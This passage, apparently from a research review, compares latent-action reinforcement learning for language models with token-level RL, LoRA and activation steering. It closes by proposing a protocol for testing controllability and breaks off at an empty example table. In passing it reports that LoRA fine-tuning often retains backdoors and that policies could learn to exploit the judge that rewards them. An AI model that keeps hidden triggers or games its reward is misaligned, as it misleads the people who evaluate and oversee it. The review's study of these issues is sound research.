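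nats, which is 1.8 for 16 replies and 4.5 for 256. Running this on the fine-tuned CoLA and Llama would put both under the same pressure from the same faulty reward. It would cover only replies that the models already produce, so larger distances would require checkpoints from RL.

### What the restriction costs

Freezing the world model preserves its unwanted behaviour as well as its wanted behaviour. The 64-token limit at each step can exclude gibberish, but it can also exclude a style that the world model rarely ranks first. For example, to get replies in a regional dialect with unusual spellings, a developer might have to fine-tune the world model and lose the protection of freezing it.

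The four styles hardly test this trade-off, because the world model's fine-tuning data already included examples of each. The BWArea experiment with the purple sky required stranger output, and the frozen world model did not prevent broken grammar. Robustness on familiar styles is useful, but it doesn't show how far the codes can move a model toward an unfamiliar style.

### Training fewer weights at the token level

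Token-level RL doesn't have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and adds a small correction,

W + (α/r)BA,

where training changes only the narrow matrices A and B. The rank r sets their width and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 1 reduces the number of trainable weights from about 16.8 million to 8,192.

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) used LoRA for token-level RL from human feedback and still got good results after removing the KL penalty. Jia and colleagues attribute the same kind of robustness to latent actions, but LoRA showed it without any codes. The experiment used a different reward model, so LoRA might still have failed on the four styles, but LoRA is an obvious baseline that the CoLA paper lacks.

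More recent work makes the comparison more important, because CoLA's policy has about two billion parameters and RL may need to train far fewer. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full training in RL, even at minimal ranks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a LoRA variant that can reduce the trainable part of the update to a single number.

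LoRA still involves a trade-off between learning new behaviour and keeping earlier abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA loses some of those abilities. Penalising changes to the weights that matter most for them reduced this loss by about 4 percentage points, but a stronger penalty reduced or slowed learning. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that LoRA also often keeps backdoors, which are unwanted behaviours set off by a hidden trigger, whereas full fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite them. A frozen world model could retain unwanted behaviours in the same way.

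The damage also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL preserves earlier abilities much better than supervised tuning when both do equally well on the new task. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, and RL tended to find solutions with a small divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised tuning causes more forgetting than RL. Llama's 13-point loss on GSM8K came from supervised tuning, so it is poor evidence that token-level RL would have done the same damage.

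Jia and colleagues also did not tune the baseline's penalty. They report only two coefficients, and at 0.01 the baseline roughly matched CoLA in two of the four styles. A slightly larger value might have helped or hindered it in the other two. The right setting depends on the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some recent large-scale training for long reasoning omits the penalty altogether. But rewards for reasoning often come from checking the answer, which leaves less to exploit than a learned judgement of style.

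The closest rival comes from the same laboratory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Adapter*, argue that a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting on unseen prompts, because it applies only to the training data. Their method keeps the original model π₁ frozen and learns a score Q̂ for each possible next token a in a context s. The customised model chooses tokens with probability

π̃(a | s) ∝ exp[(α₀ log π₁(a | s) + Q̂(s, a)) / α̃].

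A larger α₀ gives more weight to the original model, and a larger α̃ makes the choice more random. The adapter learns directly from preference pairs, so it has no separate reward model to exploit, though it can still learn the wrong preferences from poor pairs. Li and colleagues tested Q-Adapter with Llama 3.1 on the dataset by Cheng, Xie and colleagues, and report that it learned the new preferences and retained existing knowledge better than the methods they compared it with. The CoLA paper cites Q-Adapter but doesn't compare the two, although both start from Llama 3.1 and probably use the same four styles.

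*BAPO* (2024), another study of forgetting, uses the same styles and tests both general alignment and knowledge after tuning. The CoLA paper's three benchmarks cover only knowledge and mathematics, so a model could keep its scores on all three and still become less safe.

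## Do other ways of building the action space give the same picture?

CoLA and BWArea have 64 codes and pick a new one for every token. Other action spaces range from ten actions to ten trillion, and in some an action lasts for several tokens or a whole reply. In nearly all of these other systems an optimiser chooses the actions, so they add more evidence about reach and side effects than about whether a person could use the codes.

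### One action for a whole reply

RL on learned actions in text is older than today's large language models. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, built dialogue systems in which a single latent action determines an entire reply. An encoder reads the conversation c and assigns probabilities to the actions z, and a decoder turns the chosen action into words x:

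p(x | c) = Σ p(x | z) p(z | c), summed over the actions z.

In the categorical version, an action is a list of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) combinations. In the continuous version, an action is a list of 200 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

The decoder in this formula receives only the action, so the conversation can affect the reply only through the choice of action. By design, an action therefore gives the same distribution of replies in every conversation, whereas a CoLA code can have a different effect in each context. This consistency would not help a person much, because nobody could learn ten trillion actions. The paper also does not examine what individual actions mean.

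RL changes only the encoder. A conversation with ten 20-word replies takes ten decisions instead of the 200 that word-level RL needs.

The first test, DealOrNoDeal, is a negotiation over how to divide a few objects. In the second, MultiWOZ, customers ask about things like train times, and a dialogue succeeds if the system provides everything the customer asked for. Zhao and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss on human dialogue, which rises as a model moves away from human language.

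| Test | Actions | Task result, before and after RL | Perplexity, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DealOrNoDeal (reward) | words | 3.75 → 7.61 | 5.23 → 8.23 |
| DealOrNoDeal (reward) | latent | 2.65 → 7.27 | 5.35 → 6.14 |
| MultiWOZ (success) | words | 61.0% → 79.1% | 3.98 → 17.11 |
| MultiWOZ (success) | latent | 57.4% → 79.2% | 4.05 → 5.22 |

RL with latent actions did no better overall at the tasks than word-level RL. It earned slightly less in the negotiation and succeeded in about one more dialogue per 1,000 on MultiWOZ. The paper reports an 18-point improvement over the previous best result, but that result came from a model without RL, and word-level RL improved on it by the same amount.

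The two methods differed in how much they damaged the model's language. On MultiWOZ, word-level RL raised the prediction loss by 1.46 nats per word, while latent-action RL raised it by 0.25. The word-level model had learned to string together train numbers, days and places, which satisfied the scoring program but made no sense. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human reply, fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The latent model's score fell less, from 19.1 to 12.8.

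In the negotiation, the word-level model learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. After RL, it used only five different replies across all the test scenarios. RL increased the latent model's number of different replies from 58 to 202.

This is decent evidence of selectivity, and in one respect it is better than CoLA's. Zhao and colleagues plotted the highest reward each model reached within a given limit on perplexity, which compares the models at equal damage to their language. They also tried to protect the word-level baseline's language by alternating RL with ordinary training on human dialogue. On MultiWOZ, this improved the language but held back the reward. However, RL could change the whole word-level model, while the latent model's decoder stayed frozen. The CoLA experiments have the same confound, so freezing the decoder might explain the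 result in both cases.

The paper also gives an early example of the problem with training on hindsight actions. In one version of training, the decoder received actions inferred from the finished reply. In a "lite" version, it received actions that the encoder chose from the preceding conversation alone. On DealOrNoDeal, the lite version had a perplexity of 5.35 with both categorical and continuous actions, while the first version had 80.4 with categorical actions and about 110,000 with continuous ones. These estimates average over sampled actions, and a small sample could exaggerate the gap, but its direction agrees with CoLA's poor result after fine-tuning on hindsight actions from narrow data.

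CoLA's remedy of taking the codes from the policy during fine-tuning might train the world model to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues' decoder can't ignore its action, because the action is its only source of information about the conversation. In their lite version, however, the choice of action could become too certain, which left RL too little variety to explore. They fixed this with a small penalty. With categorical actions, the best negotiation reward was 7.27 with the penalty and 4.23 without it. Continuous actions reached 6.67 with the penalty, but RL on them was often unstable. Zhao and colleagues suspect that RL moved into regions where the decoder had no training.

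Later work has kept one action per reply. He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, learned actions from recorded emotional-support and persuasion dialogues and used them to guide a frozen model with 1.8 billion parameters. On one emotional-support test, the success rate was 90% with RL and 62% without it. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reached 63%, so the actions gave no advantage without RL. However, none of the baselines used token-level RL, and the RL stage also trained the module that translates actions for the language model, so better action choices may not account for the whole gain.

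*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) groups whole utterances by similarity of meaning and treats each group as an action. A person might find these actions easier to use, because they could read a few utterances from a group before choosing it, which would tell them far more than a list of single tokens.

### Codes for conversations about images

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, by Li, Lang and colleagues, applies CoLA's design to models that take images as well as text. It uses versions of Qwen2.5-VL with three and seven billion parameters, and each token gets one of 128 codes.

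The new difficulty is finding enough training data. RL can only use the codes in ways the world model has learned to handle, so the codes have to be learned from varied text. Text with matching images is scarce, and much of it consists of captions, news and encyclopedia pages. The researchers gathered 14 million images with about 1 billion tokens of text. Codes learned from these alone might capture the choices made in writing a caption but miss those made in a playful conversation. Plain text is plentiful, but training on it directly could produce a policy that relies on the text and ignores the image.

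Their solution is a cross-modal projector, a small network that takes the embedding of a text and estimates what the embedding would have been if an image had come with it. For each number in the embedding, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. Training on real pairs minimises

½ (‖(e_pair − μ) / σ‖² + ‖log σ²‖₁),

where e_pair is the actual embedding of the text and image together. The first term penalises errors relative to the predicted spread, and the second stops the projector from avoiding that penalty by predicting an enormous spread.

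Plain text has no e_pair to compare with the estimate. A reverse projector P′ therefore converts the estimate back into a text embedding, and a cycle-consistency loss rewards a successful round trip:

P′(P(e_text)) ≈ e_text.

This preserves the content of the text but doesn't test whether the imagined image is plausible, since two projectors that left every embedding unchanged would satisfy it perfectly. Continued training on real pairs rules out that solution, at least for text similar to the text in those pairs.

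The researchers also added less text than the 627-billion-token size of its main source suggests. Limited computing power restricted them to 500,000 sequences from that source, each at most 2,048 tokens long. That is at most about 1 billion tokens, roughly as many as the paired data already contained.

Li, Lang and colleagues compared token-level and latent-action RL on two benchmarks. In one, the model comments on an image in the voice of a given character. In the other, it adapts its reply to the user's role and situation. A judge model rated each reply, and the score is that rating as a percentage of the rating for a reference reply. Four RL algorithms, two model sizes and four test sets gave 32 comparisons. Latent-action RL scored higher in 29, tied in one and scored lower in two.

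Latent actions led by 4 points on average, but the lead shrank from 5.6 points with the three-billion-parameter model to 2.4 with the larger one. On the larger model, they led by about 3.5 points on tests similar to the training data and 1.2 on less familiar ones. The paper describes the gains at both sizes as a sign of scalability, but two model sizes with a shrinking lead are weak evidence for that.

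The same judge, with the same instructions, gave both the reward during RL and the test score, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge would also score high on the test. Latent actions did better on every rating, including fluency, tone and factual consistency, but the reward included all of these ratings. The results cannot establish selectivity without a test of some unrelated ability.

The researchers also removed parts of the method, using the smaller model and one RL algorithm:

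| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Token-level RL | 83.1 |
| Latent actions, full method | 89.3 |
| No cycle-consistency loss | 87.0 |
| No projector | 88.0 |
| No text-only data | 86.5 |

Leaving out the plain text did the most harm, as expected from the argument about coverage. But the version without it still beat token-level RL by 3.4 points, so more than half of the full method's lead didn't depend on the extra coverage. Using the projector without the cycle-consistency loss was slightly worse than having no projector. Such small differences are uncertain, because the reported spread comes from repeated evaluations and doesn't include the variation between training runs.

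One control is better than its counterpart in the CoLA paper. The researchers trained the ordinary models further on the same extra data, fine-tuned them, and reported their scores on the actual tasks. The smaller model's average fell from 81.7 to 81.4, so exposure to more text is unlikely to explain the lead. However, the control did not include RL.

Changing the number of codes barely changed the average, which was 89.6 with 64 codes, 89.3 with 128 and 89.7 with 256. If the limit on reachable tokens were hurting performance on these tasks, doubling the number of codes should have raised the average. The result also suggests that RL is not very sensitive to the size of the action space within this range, which would weaken the argument that RL is easier because the action space is small. Latent-action RL took 8% longer than token-level RL, because the model had to predict a code before each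 token.

Li, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what concepts their codes capture. They tested reach with an optimiser. The codes also produced more varied responses during RL, which is evidence of responsiveness. They did not test consistency or calibration.

### Ten options for each token

None of these comparisons measures how much a policy loses by having to choose without hindsight. *OLLM* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2026) comes close to measuring it. Its "options-based large language model" replaces the usual next-token distribution with ten alternatives, called options, and selects one at each step.

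The design resembles CoLA's but is much smaller. During training, an encoder receives the context embedding h and the actual next token, and assigns a probability to each option. A decoder D then turns the chosen option z into a correction to the embedding,

h̃ = h + D(z, h),

and the model's original output layer converts h̃ into token probabilities. The underlying model has about 1.7 billion parameters and stays frozen, so only 1.56% of the parameters are trainable. A policy learns at the same time to predict the encoder's most likely option from h alone.

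To keep all ten options in use, the training loss includes the divergence between the encoder's probabilities and a uniform distribution, with a weight that adjusts automatically to hold the divergence near 0.2. If that is an average per token in nats, the encoder's entropy is about 2.1 nats out of a possible 2.3, because the divergence equals log 10 minus the entropy. An option drawn from these probabilities can then carry at most 0.2 nats of information about the next token, a limit the paper doesn't discuss. By comparison, CoLA's drop in loss is 1.32. The divergence term works much like the penalty on information in the Free Transformer.

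Sharma and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on olympiad-level problems:

| Model and selection method | Correct tokens | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA baseline | about 74% | about 51% |
| OLLM, ideal selector | about 83% | about 70% |
| OLLM, learned policy | not reported | not reported |

The paper doesn't explain how the ideal selector works, but it must use information that is unavailable during normal generation, such as the next token of a reference solution. The 70% is therefore an upper limit on what a policy could achieve, and the paper presents it as one. There is no figure for how much of the 19-point gap a real policy would close, which is what matters for control.

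The comparison also gives only OLLM the benefit of an ideal selector. If the selector could choose from the baseline's ten most likely tokens at each step, the right token would be among them much more than 74% of the time, and quite possibly more than 83%. The baseline would also get more than 51% of the answers right if someone who knew them could pick the best of several attempts. Without one of these comparisons, the 70% is no evidence that OLLM's options are better than ordinary alternatives.

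According to the abstract, working in the small option space makes reward optimisation "far more sample-efficient" and reduces problems such as switching languages. The experiments include no reward optimisation. The policy learns only by imitation, and the discussion leaves RL to future work.

The appendix shows what the options do in a few contexts. After "he adds jelly", all ten produce "beans". After a description of a grid as "like a", six produce "big" and the other four produce "large", "huge", "chess" and "square". With five different words, empowerment over the next token is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, out of a possible 3.3 for ten options. The model is responsive where the context allows it, as BWArea's fluent sentences suggested. But the encoder can assign the same token to different options in different contexts. Sharma and colleagues consider this an advantage, although it works against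 consistency.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) studies models that produce hidden representations as intermediate steps towards an answer. On a Tetris-like task, a model performed strongly with ideal representations but only slightly better than chance with its own. The models' own representations were also very similar to one another and unlike the ideal ones. These representations are not actions, and a policy choosing from ten options might do better, but the study shows that results with an ideal selector can be misleading about what a model achieves on its own.

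### Actions that last several tokens

Latent actions can make RL easier by offering fewer options at each decision or by requiring fewer decisions. CoLA, OLLM and the image-and-text system only reduce the number of options. Zhao and colleagues' system reduces the number of decisions, but it differs from word-level RL in so many other ways that the experiment can't isolate the benefit of making fewer decisions.

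An experiment outside language does isolate it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, first trained sequence models to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved around a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The researchers then froze each model and trained a controller to adjust its internal activations. The controller's code at step t is

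zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁,

where z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code and βₜ is a learned switch between 0 and 1. When the switch is near 0, the old code stays in force, and when it is near 1, the new code replaces it. During training the controller receives information about the whole sequence, including the future, and pays a penalty for the information it puts into the codes.

The switch learned to stay near 0 until the agent reached one location and set off for the next, although training included no labels for these moments. Individual codes came to mean actions like "go to blue", and they kept that meaning in new layouts. Neither CoLA nor BWArea has this kind of evidence that its codes are consistent.

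The agent then had to learn through RL to visit locations in new orders and in longer sequences than in training, with a reward only for completing the whole sequence. Ordinary RL on the agent's moves failed, because random sampling succeeded about once in a million attempts. RL on the codes reached a high success rate. When Kobayashi and colleagues forced the controller to pick a new code at every step, it started with a fairly high success rate but did not learn within a million episodes. That version is the closest to CoLA's schedule, and its failure suggests that the duration of an action can matter more than the number of options.

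Training the controller and the sequence model together also failed, usually because the controller switched once at the start and never again. This suggests that freezing Llama while learning the codes, as CoLA does, is safer than joint training, as in BWArea.

The results come from 30 runs per method, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the tasks suited the method. Each task was a series of separate trips, and the training data consisted of agents making such trips. A persuasive letter may not divide so neatly into separate parts. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting was controlled, and they suggest reasoning in language models as a next step.

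They also tested something close to control by hand. They used labelled data to train one controller for each destination, then switched the controllers on in the right order. The agents completed new tasks at a high rate without any RL. A text equivalent would be to activate a "summarise" code and then an "apologise" code, and check whether the model does both.

*Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) tested actions that last four tokens in language models. Each of 32 codes is a list of numbers that the program adds to the model's internal activations for all four tokens. For every training example, the method samples eight sequences of codes, keeps the one that makes the correct text most likely, and trains the model and the code selector on it. Across 24 combinations of models and question-answering datasets, accuracy averaged 6.6 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.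 The comparison used equal data and numbers of updates, but the search makes each update take more compute, and the paper did not compare the method with token-level RL.

Yu and colleagues also disabled individual codes and found that this affected particular subtasks, for example in six-digit arithmetic. A code that is necessary for one step of a calculation has a stable role there, but the test doesn't show that inserting the code elsewhere would produce the same step.

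A longer action does not always give more control. In *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) replaced frequent phrases in the output of AI agents with single new symbols, which reduced the number of action tokens by 27% on one question-answering test. The method selects phrases whose continuation is predictable and leaves search queries and numbers as ordinary text. This makes the agents faster but gives a user no new way to steer them, because there is little to decide in the phrases it replaces. CoLA's codes, by contrast, carry information about the uncertain parts.

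| System | One action lasts | Number of actions | Who chose in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | one token | 64 | RL policy or tree search |
| Li, Lang and colleagues | one token | 128 | RL policy |
| Sharma and colleagues | one token | 10 | ideal selector |
| Yu and colleagues | four tokens | 32 | learned selector |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | until the switch changes it | continuous | RL policy |
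| Zhao and colleagues | one reply | about ten trillion, or continuous | RL policy |

Actions that cover a whole reply suit goals such as making a different offer, where many wordings would do, while single-token codes are better suited to controlling the exact wording. An action in Zhao and colleagues' categorical system carries at most 43 bits for a whole reply, while 20 of CoLA's single-token codes carry up to 120 bits.

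All the language models in the table are small by current standards, with at most about ten billion parameters. Yang and colleagues say in their survey that it is an open question whether the benefits of BWArea and CoLA will hold beyond the moderate scales tested so far. Larger models are usually already better at exploring and following instructions, so a latent action space may have less to improve.

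## What would a fair test of controllability look like?

A fair test would measure how close the model comes to a requested output, from how many contexts it can do so, and what else changes. Neither the BWArea paper nor the CoLA paper reports such a test. Researchers who steer language models by other means have built several such tests, most of which need only one addition to test latent actions.

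### Too little, too much, or the wrong thing

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, had models rewrite texts on request. They placed the original, the request and the result in a "goal space" with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas compute each one from the text and scale it from 0 to 1. With z₀ for the original, z* for the request and ẑ for the result, the steering error is the distance ‖z* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

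- miscalibration, the error along the requested direction divided by the distance requested
- orthogonality, the error at right angles to that direction divided by the distance the text moved.

Suppose a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.3, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.6. The steering error is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. Miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the model made half the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.3/0.36 = 0.83, because most of the movement was in formality.

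When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random choice, and its median orthogonality was 0.718. It did worse on requests that went against the usual pattern, such as requests for harder but less formal text. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were barely smaller.

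Chang and colleagues also ran token-level RL on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the size CoLA uses, with steering error as the penalty. In a two-dimensional version of the task, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while keeping the best of 128 attempts from the untrained model gave 0.210. These results can serve as a baseline for CoLA. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the untrained model's score looks better than it should because the model copied the original word for word in 13% of cases. A model that ignores every request has no side effects, so a selectivity score is of little use without a measure of reach.

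### AxBench and the labelling problem

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether a method could bring a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. They compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which adds a vector to the numbers passing between a model's layers and leaves its weights alone. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

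3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the question therefore scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The researchers chose each method's steering strength on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting scored an average of 0.894 over 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, and the fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. The best activation method scored 0.543, and most others scored below 0.25.

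One of the weak methods used sparse autoencoders, which resemble latent actions in that they learn a dictionary of features from unlabelled data, and somebody then has to work out which feature matches a request. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected a concept in existing text, it steered slightly worse than the feature whose automatic label matched the concept (0.157 against 0.165). The equivalent for CoLA would be to find the code that the inverse dynamics model assigns most often to formal text and expect it to make text formal. A tester should instead measure what a code does when someone chooses it.

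In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's performance on AxBench by using supervision to select and label the features. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from how requests were matched to features. Latent actions could fail a test for the same reason, even if the codes were good.

### The 2026 benchmarks

AxBench measures only two side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, which covers 23 methods and adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and more. One of the methods comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), who found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others very little, and trained activation steering to imitate this. Their method beats prompting on AxBench's score. But when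 SteerScope's evaluation combined eleven side effects, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage.

Prompting leads by even more when the request is exact. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer in lowercase, in one sentence, without commas, with a question at the end, or with a fixed closing sentence. Prompting succeeded 90 to 96% of the time, compared with 28 to 39% for the best internal methods. No internal method ever produced the fixed closing sentence.

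*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) found the same weakness by making requests gradually more specific, for example from showing enthusiasm to including the word "hooray". On one model, a simple steering vector's score fell from 2.76 out of 4 on the broadest requests to 0.07 on the most specific, while prompting stayed at about 3. Latent actions might do better on specific requests than on broad ones, because a single code can produce "hooray" if that is the most likely token under it, whereas enthusiasm has to last for hundreds of codes.

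These tests mostly check whether a property is present. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether they could produce a requested amount of a property. They requested average scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 on each of seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour. They measured how each trait's score rose with steering strength on ten calibration questions, used this to choose a strength for each request, and tested that strength on ten new questions. With Llama 3.1, 22 of the 28 requests were within range, and the average error on those was 6.1 points. Gemma 3 had a smaller error, 4.7 points, but only 14 requests were within range. Reporting only the error would have made Gemma 3 look best, although it had the narrowest range. The test also scores averages, so replies scoring 0 and 80 in equal numbers would satisfy a request for 40.

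The correlation between requested and measured values is a poor substitute for the error between them. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama 3.1 to write with a requested pleasantness between −1 and 1. The correlation was 0.94, but the slope of the line relating measured to requested values, which they call the gain, was only 0.26. A request for 1 produced about 0.19. They traced the low gain to training samples that were rarely extreme, and more varied sampling raised it to 0.40. RL over codes could have the same problem.

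Prompting is also badly calibrated, so calibration may be where latent actions have the best chance of beating it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports that three commercial models hit a requested reading level in only 21 to 32% of passages. The text was too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the others. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), the output responded more steeply to a steering method than to prompts such as "formality: 2/7" on about 30 of 35 dimensions.

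| Benchmark | Reach | Calibration | Selectivity | Material for learning which codes to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | distance from requested goals | yes | the other text dimensions | formulas that can serve as a reward |
| Wu and colleagues | presence of a concept | no | relevance and fluency | 72 texts with each concept and 72 without |
| SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues | presence of a concept | no | language, abilities and safety | 72 contrasting pairs per concept |
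| Cai and colleagues | share of constraints met | no | relevance, coherence and task accuracy | 1,014 questions with and without each instruction |
| Xu and colleagues | presence at three levels of detail | no | relevance and fluency | 70 contrasting pairs per concept |
| Jin and colleagues | share of requests in range | yes | coherence | ten calibration questions per trait |

A tester could run all of these tests on CoLA once it is fine-tuned to follow instructions. Four of them (those by Chang, Cai, Xu and Jin) already include results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, though mostly for Meta's own tuned version. For AxBench and SteerScope, the tester would have to rerun the baselines on Llama. BWArea, with 1.1 billion parameters and little training, is probably too weak for most of the tasks.

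### Turning a request into codes

The test still needs a way to turn a goal such as "more formal" into a sequence of codes. There are at least three ways to do this, and each tests something different.

The simplest is a fixed rule. The tester gives each code k a weight wₖ for formality and shifts the policy's probabilities by

π_λ(k | x) ∝ π(k | x) exp(λwₖ),

where x is the context and λ sets the strength. If code 12 has a weight of 1, a λ of 0.69 doubles its probability relative to a code with a weight of 0. The tester estimates the weights by trying codes in calibration contexts, then uses the same 64 numbers everywhere. This works only if the codes have fairly stable effects, so it tests consistency as well as reach. It is also the closest to control by a person.

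A second option is to train a separate policy for each target, for example by rewarding formality near 0.8. This tests whether an optimiser can control the model, so the codes don't need stable meanings, but a new target of 0.7 would require another round of training.

The third option is one policy that receives the target as an input. If training leaves out some values, the tester can request them later and measure calibration properly. *Output-Space Search* (Materzok, 2026) trained a small model of this kind with RL, though without latent actions. The model received three numbers that described the desired output, along with examples of similar outputs. When the task was writing programs, removing the numbers barely changed the success rate (0.658 against 0.664). Removing the examples reduced it almost to zero, even with five attempts, so nearly all the control came from the examples.

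The same confusion could arise in CoLA, because its world model also receives the prompt. If the prompt contains "write formally", Llama may write formally regardless of the codes. The test should therefore give the target only to the policy, perhaps as an extra embedding, so that the target can affect the text only through the codes.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that combines parts of these benchmarks. It is untested.

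1. Choose the properties, target values, tolerance and contexts before generating anything. Use one scorer to train or calibrate the choice of codes and a different one for the final results.
2. Split the contexts into a calibration set and a test set, and include some kinds of text only in the test set. The formulas in *GenCtrl* give a suitable number of contexts.
3. Record what the model writes from each context without steering.
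4. Fit the rule or train the policy on the calibration set, then freeze it.
5. Generate one output per request, with every code chosen from the context and the target alone. The inverse dynamics model must not process a reference answer, and nobody may pick the best of several outputs.
6. Report the share of targets reached, the average error and the gain, the agreement between contexts, and the changes in unrelated abilities.

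A fair test should target properties of text, such as length or tone, because success at reproducing an exact passage can be misleading. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes a search for vectors that make a frozen language model output a given sentence. The search succeeded almost perfectly even for random strings of up to 28 tokens. The vectors could carry enough information to spell out the string without having any useful structure.

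The third step prevents the model from getting credit for doing nothing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) leaves out cases where the unsteered reply already shows the target, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper. A fair test should not count those cases as targets reached either, but it should keep them in the average error, since the model should still produce its usual value when asked for it.

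Unfamiliar contexts matter because side effects can be larger there. When Yang and colleagues prompted steered models in four languages other than English, the concept usually still appeared, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of 13 methods. The test should also cover many unrelated abilities. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours and found that steering one behaviour could strengthen another, even when steering the second weakened the first.

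If the model misses a target, either no sequence of codes leads to it or the rule failed to find one. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these cases by dividing the shortfall into the gap between the best possible output and the model's best, and the gap between the model's best and what the user gets. To isolate the second gap, they asked people to reproduce an image by prompting the same model that had generated it. The target was certainly possible, but judges found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory.

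A tester could do the same with CoLA by generating a text from random codes and having a person or a policy try to match its length and formality. The test needs a blind comparison, because repeated attempts improve the result even without skill. In the image study, automatic rewrites of a user's first prompt, made without knowledge of the target, achieved more than half of the users' improvement. The tester must still report the first gap, because a model that could write only one text would pass this test.

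### Controls

A high score could have causes other than useful codes. Each control below removes one of them.

| Control | How to set it up | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled codes | Renumber the codes differently in each context, then refit the rule or retrain the policy | The codes work because they keep their meaning |
| Random codebook | Use the remainder of each token's number after division by 64 | The learned codes are better than arbitrary ones |
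| Equally large model | Give a copy with a single code the same extra training, then steer it by prompting and token-level RL | The codes are responsible for gains that come from more parameters or data |
| Prompting | Put the request in words, with a few examples | Codes are needed to get this behaviour |
| Activation steering | Calibrate a steering vector on the same contexts | A frozen model can be steered from inside only with latent actions |
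| Token-level RL | Use the same reward and compute, with a tuned penalty and a LoRA version | The latent action space makes RL more effective |

Shuffling doesn't change what the model can reach, but it should make the fixed rule fail if the codes' meanings were stable. SteerScope has a similar control, a steering vector computed from training texts with shuffled labels. The fixed rule should have this control too.

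Equal compute is hard to define because CoLA's codes took about 21,500 GPU-hours to learn before anyone set a target, and token-level RL has no such step. If RL over codes then saved ten GPU-hours per target, it would take 2,150 targets to make up for those hours. A developer who downloads the finished model doesn't have to repeat this step, so the results should give the compute both with and without it.

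### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to control average sentence length and requests averages of 10, 20 and 30 words, with a tolerance of 3 words. A program can count the words, but a judge also has to check fluency, because a model could lengthen its sentences by leaving out full stops. The numbers that follow are made up, and the example uses four contexts, which is far too few for a real test.

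In the first model, the word model, the codes almost determine the next word, but the same code leads to different kinds of words in different contexts. In the second, the rhythm model, the codes say little about the next word except whether the sentence is likely to end there. Both models have a prediction loss of 1.80 nats without codes, and both write sentences of the same length when unsteered. The tester fits a fixed rule for each model on other contexts and gets these sentence lengths:

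| Context | Unsteered | Word model (10, 20, 30 requested) | Rhythm model (10, 20, 30 requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
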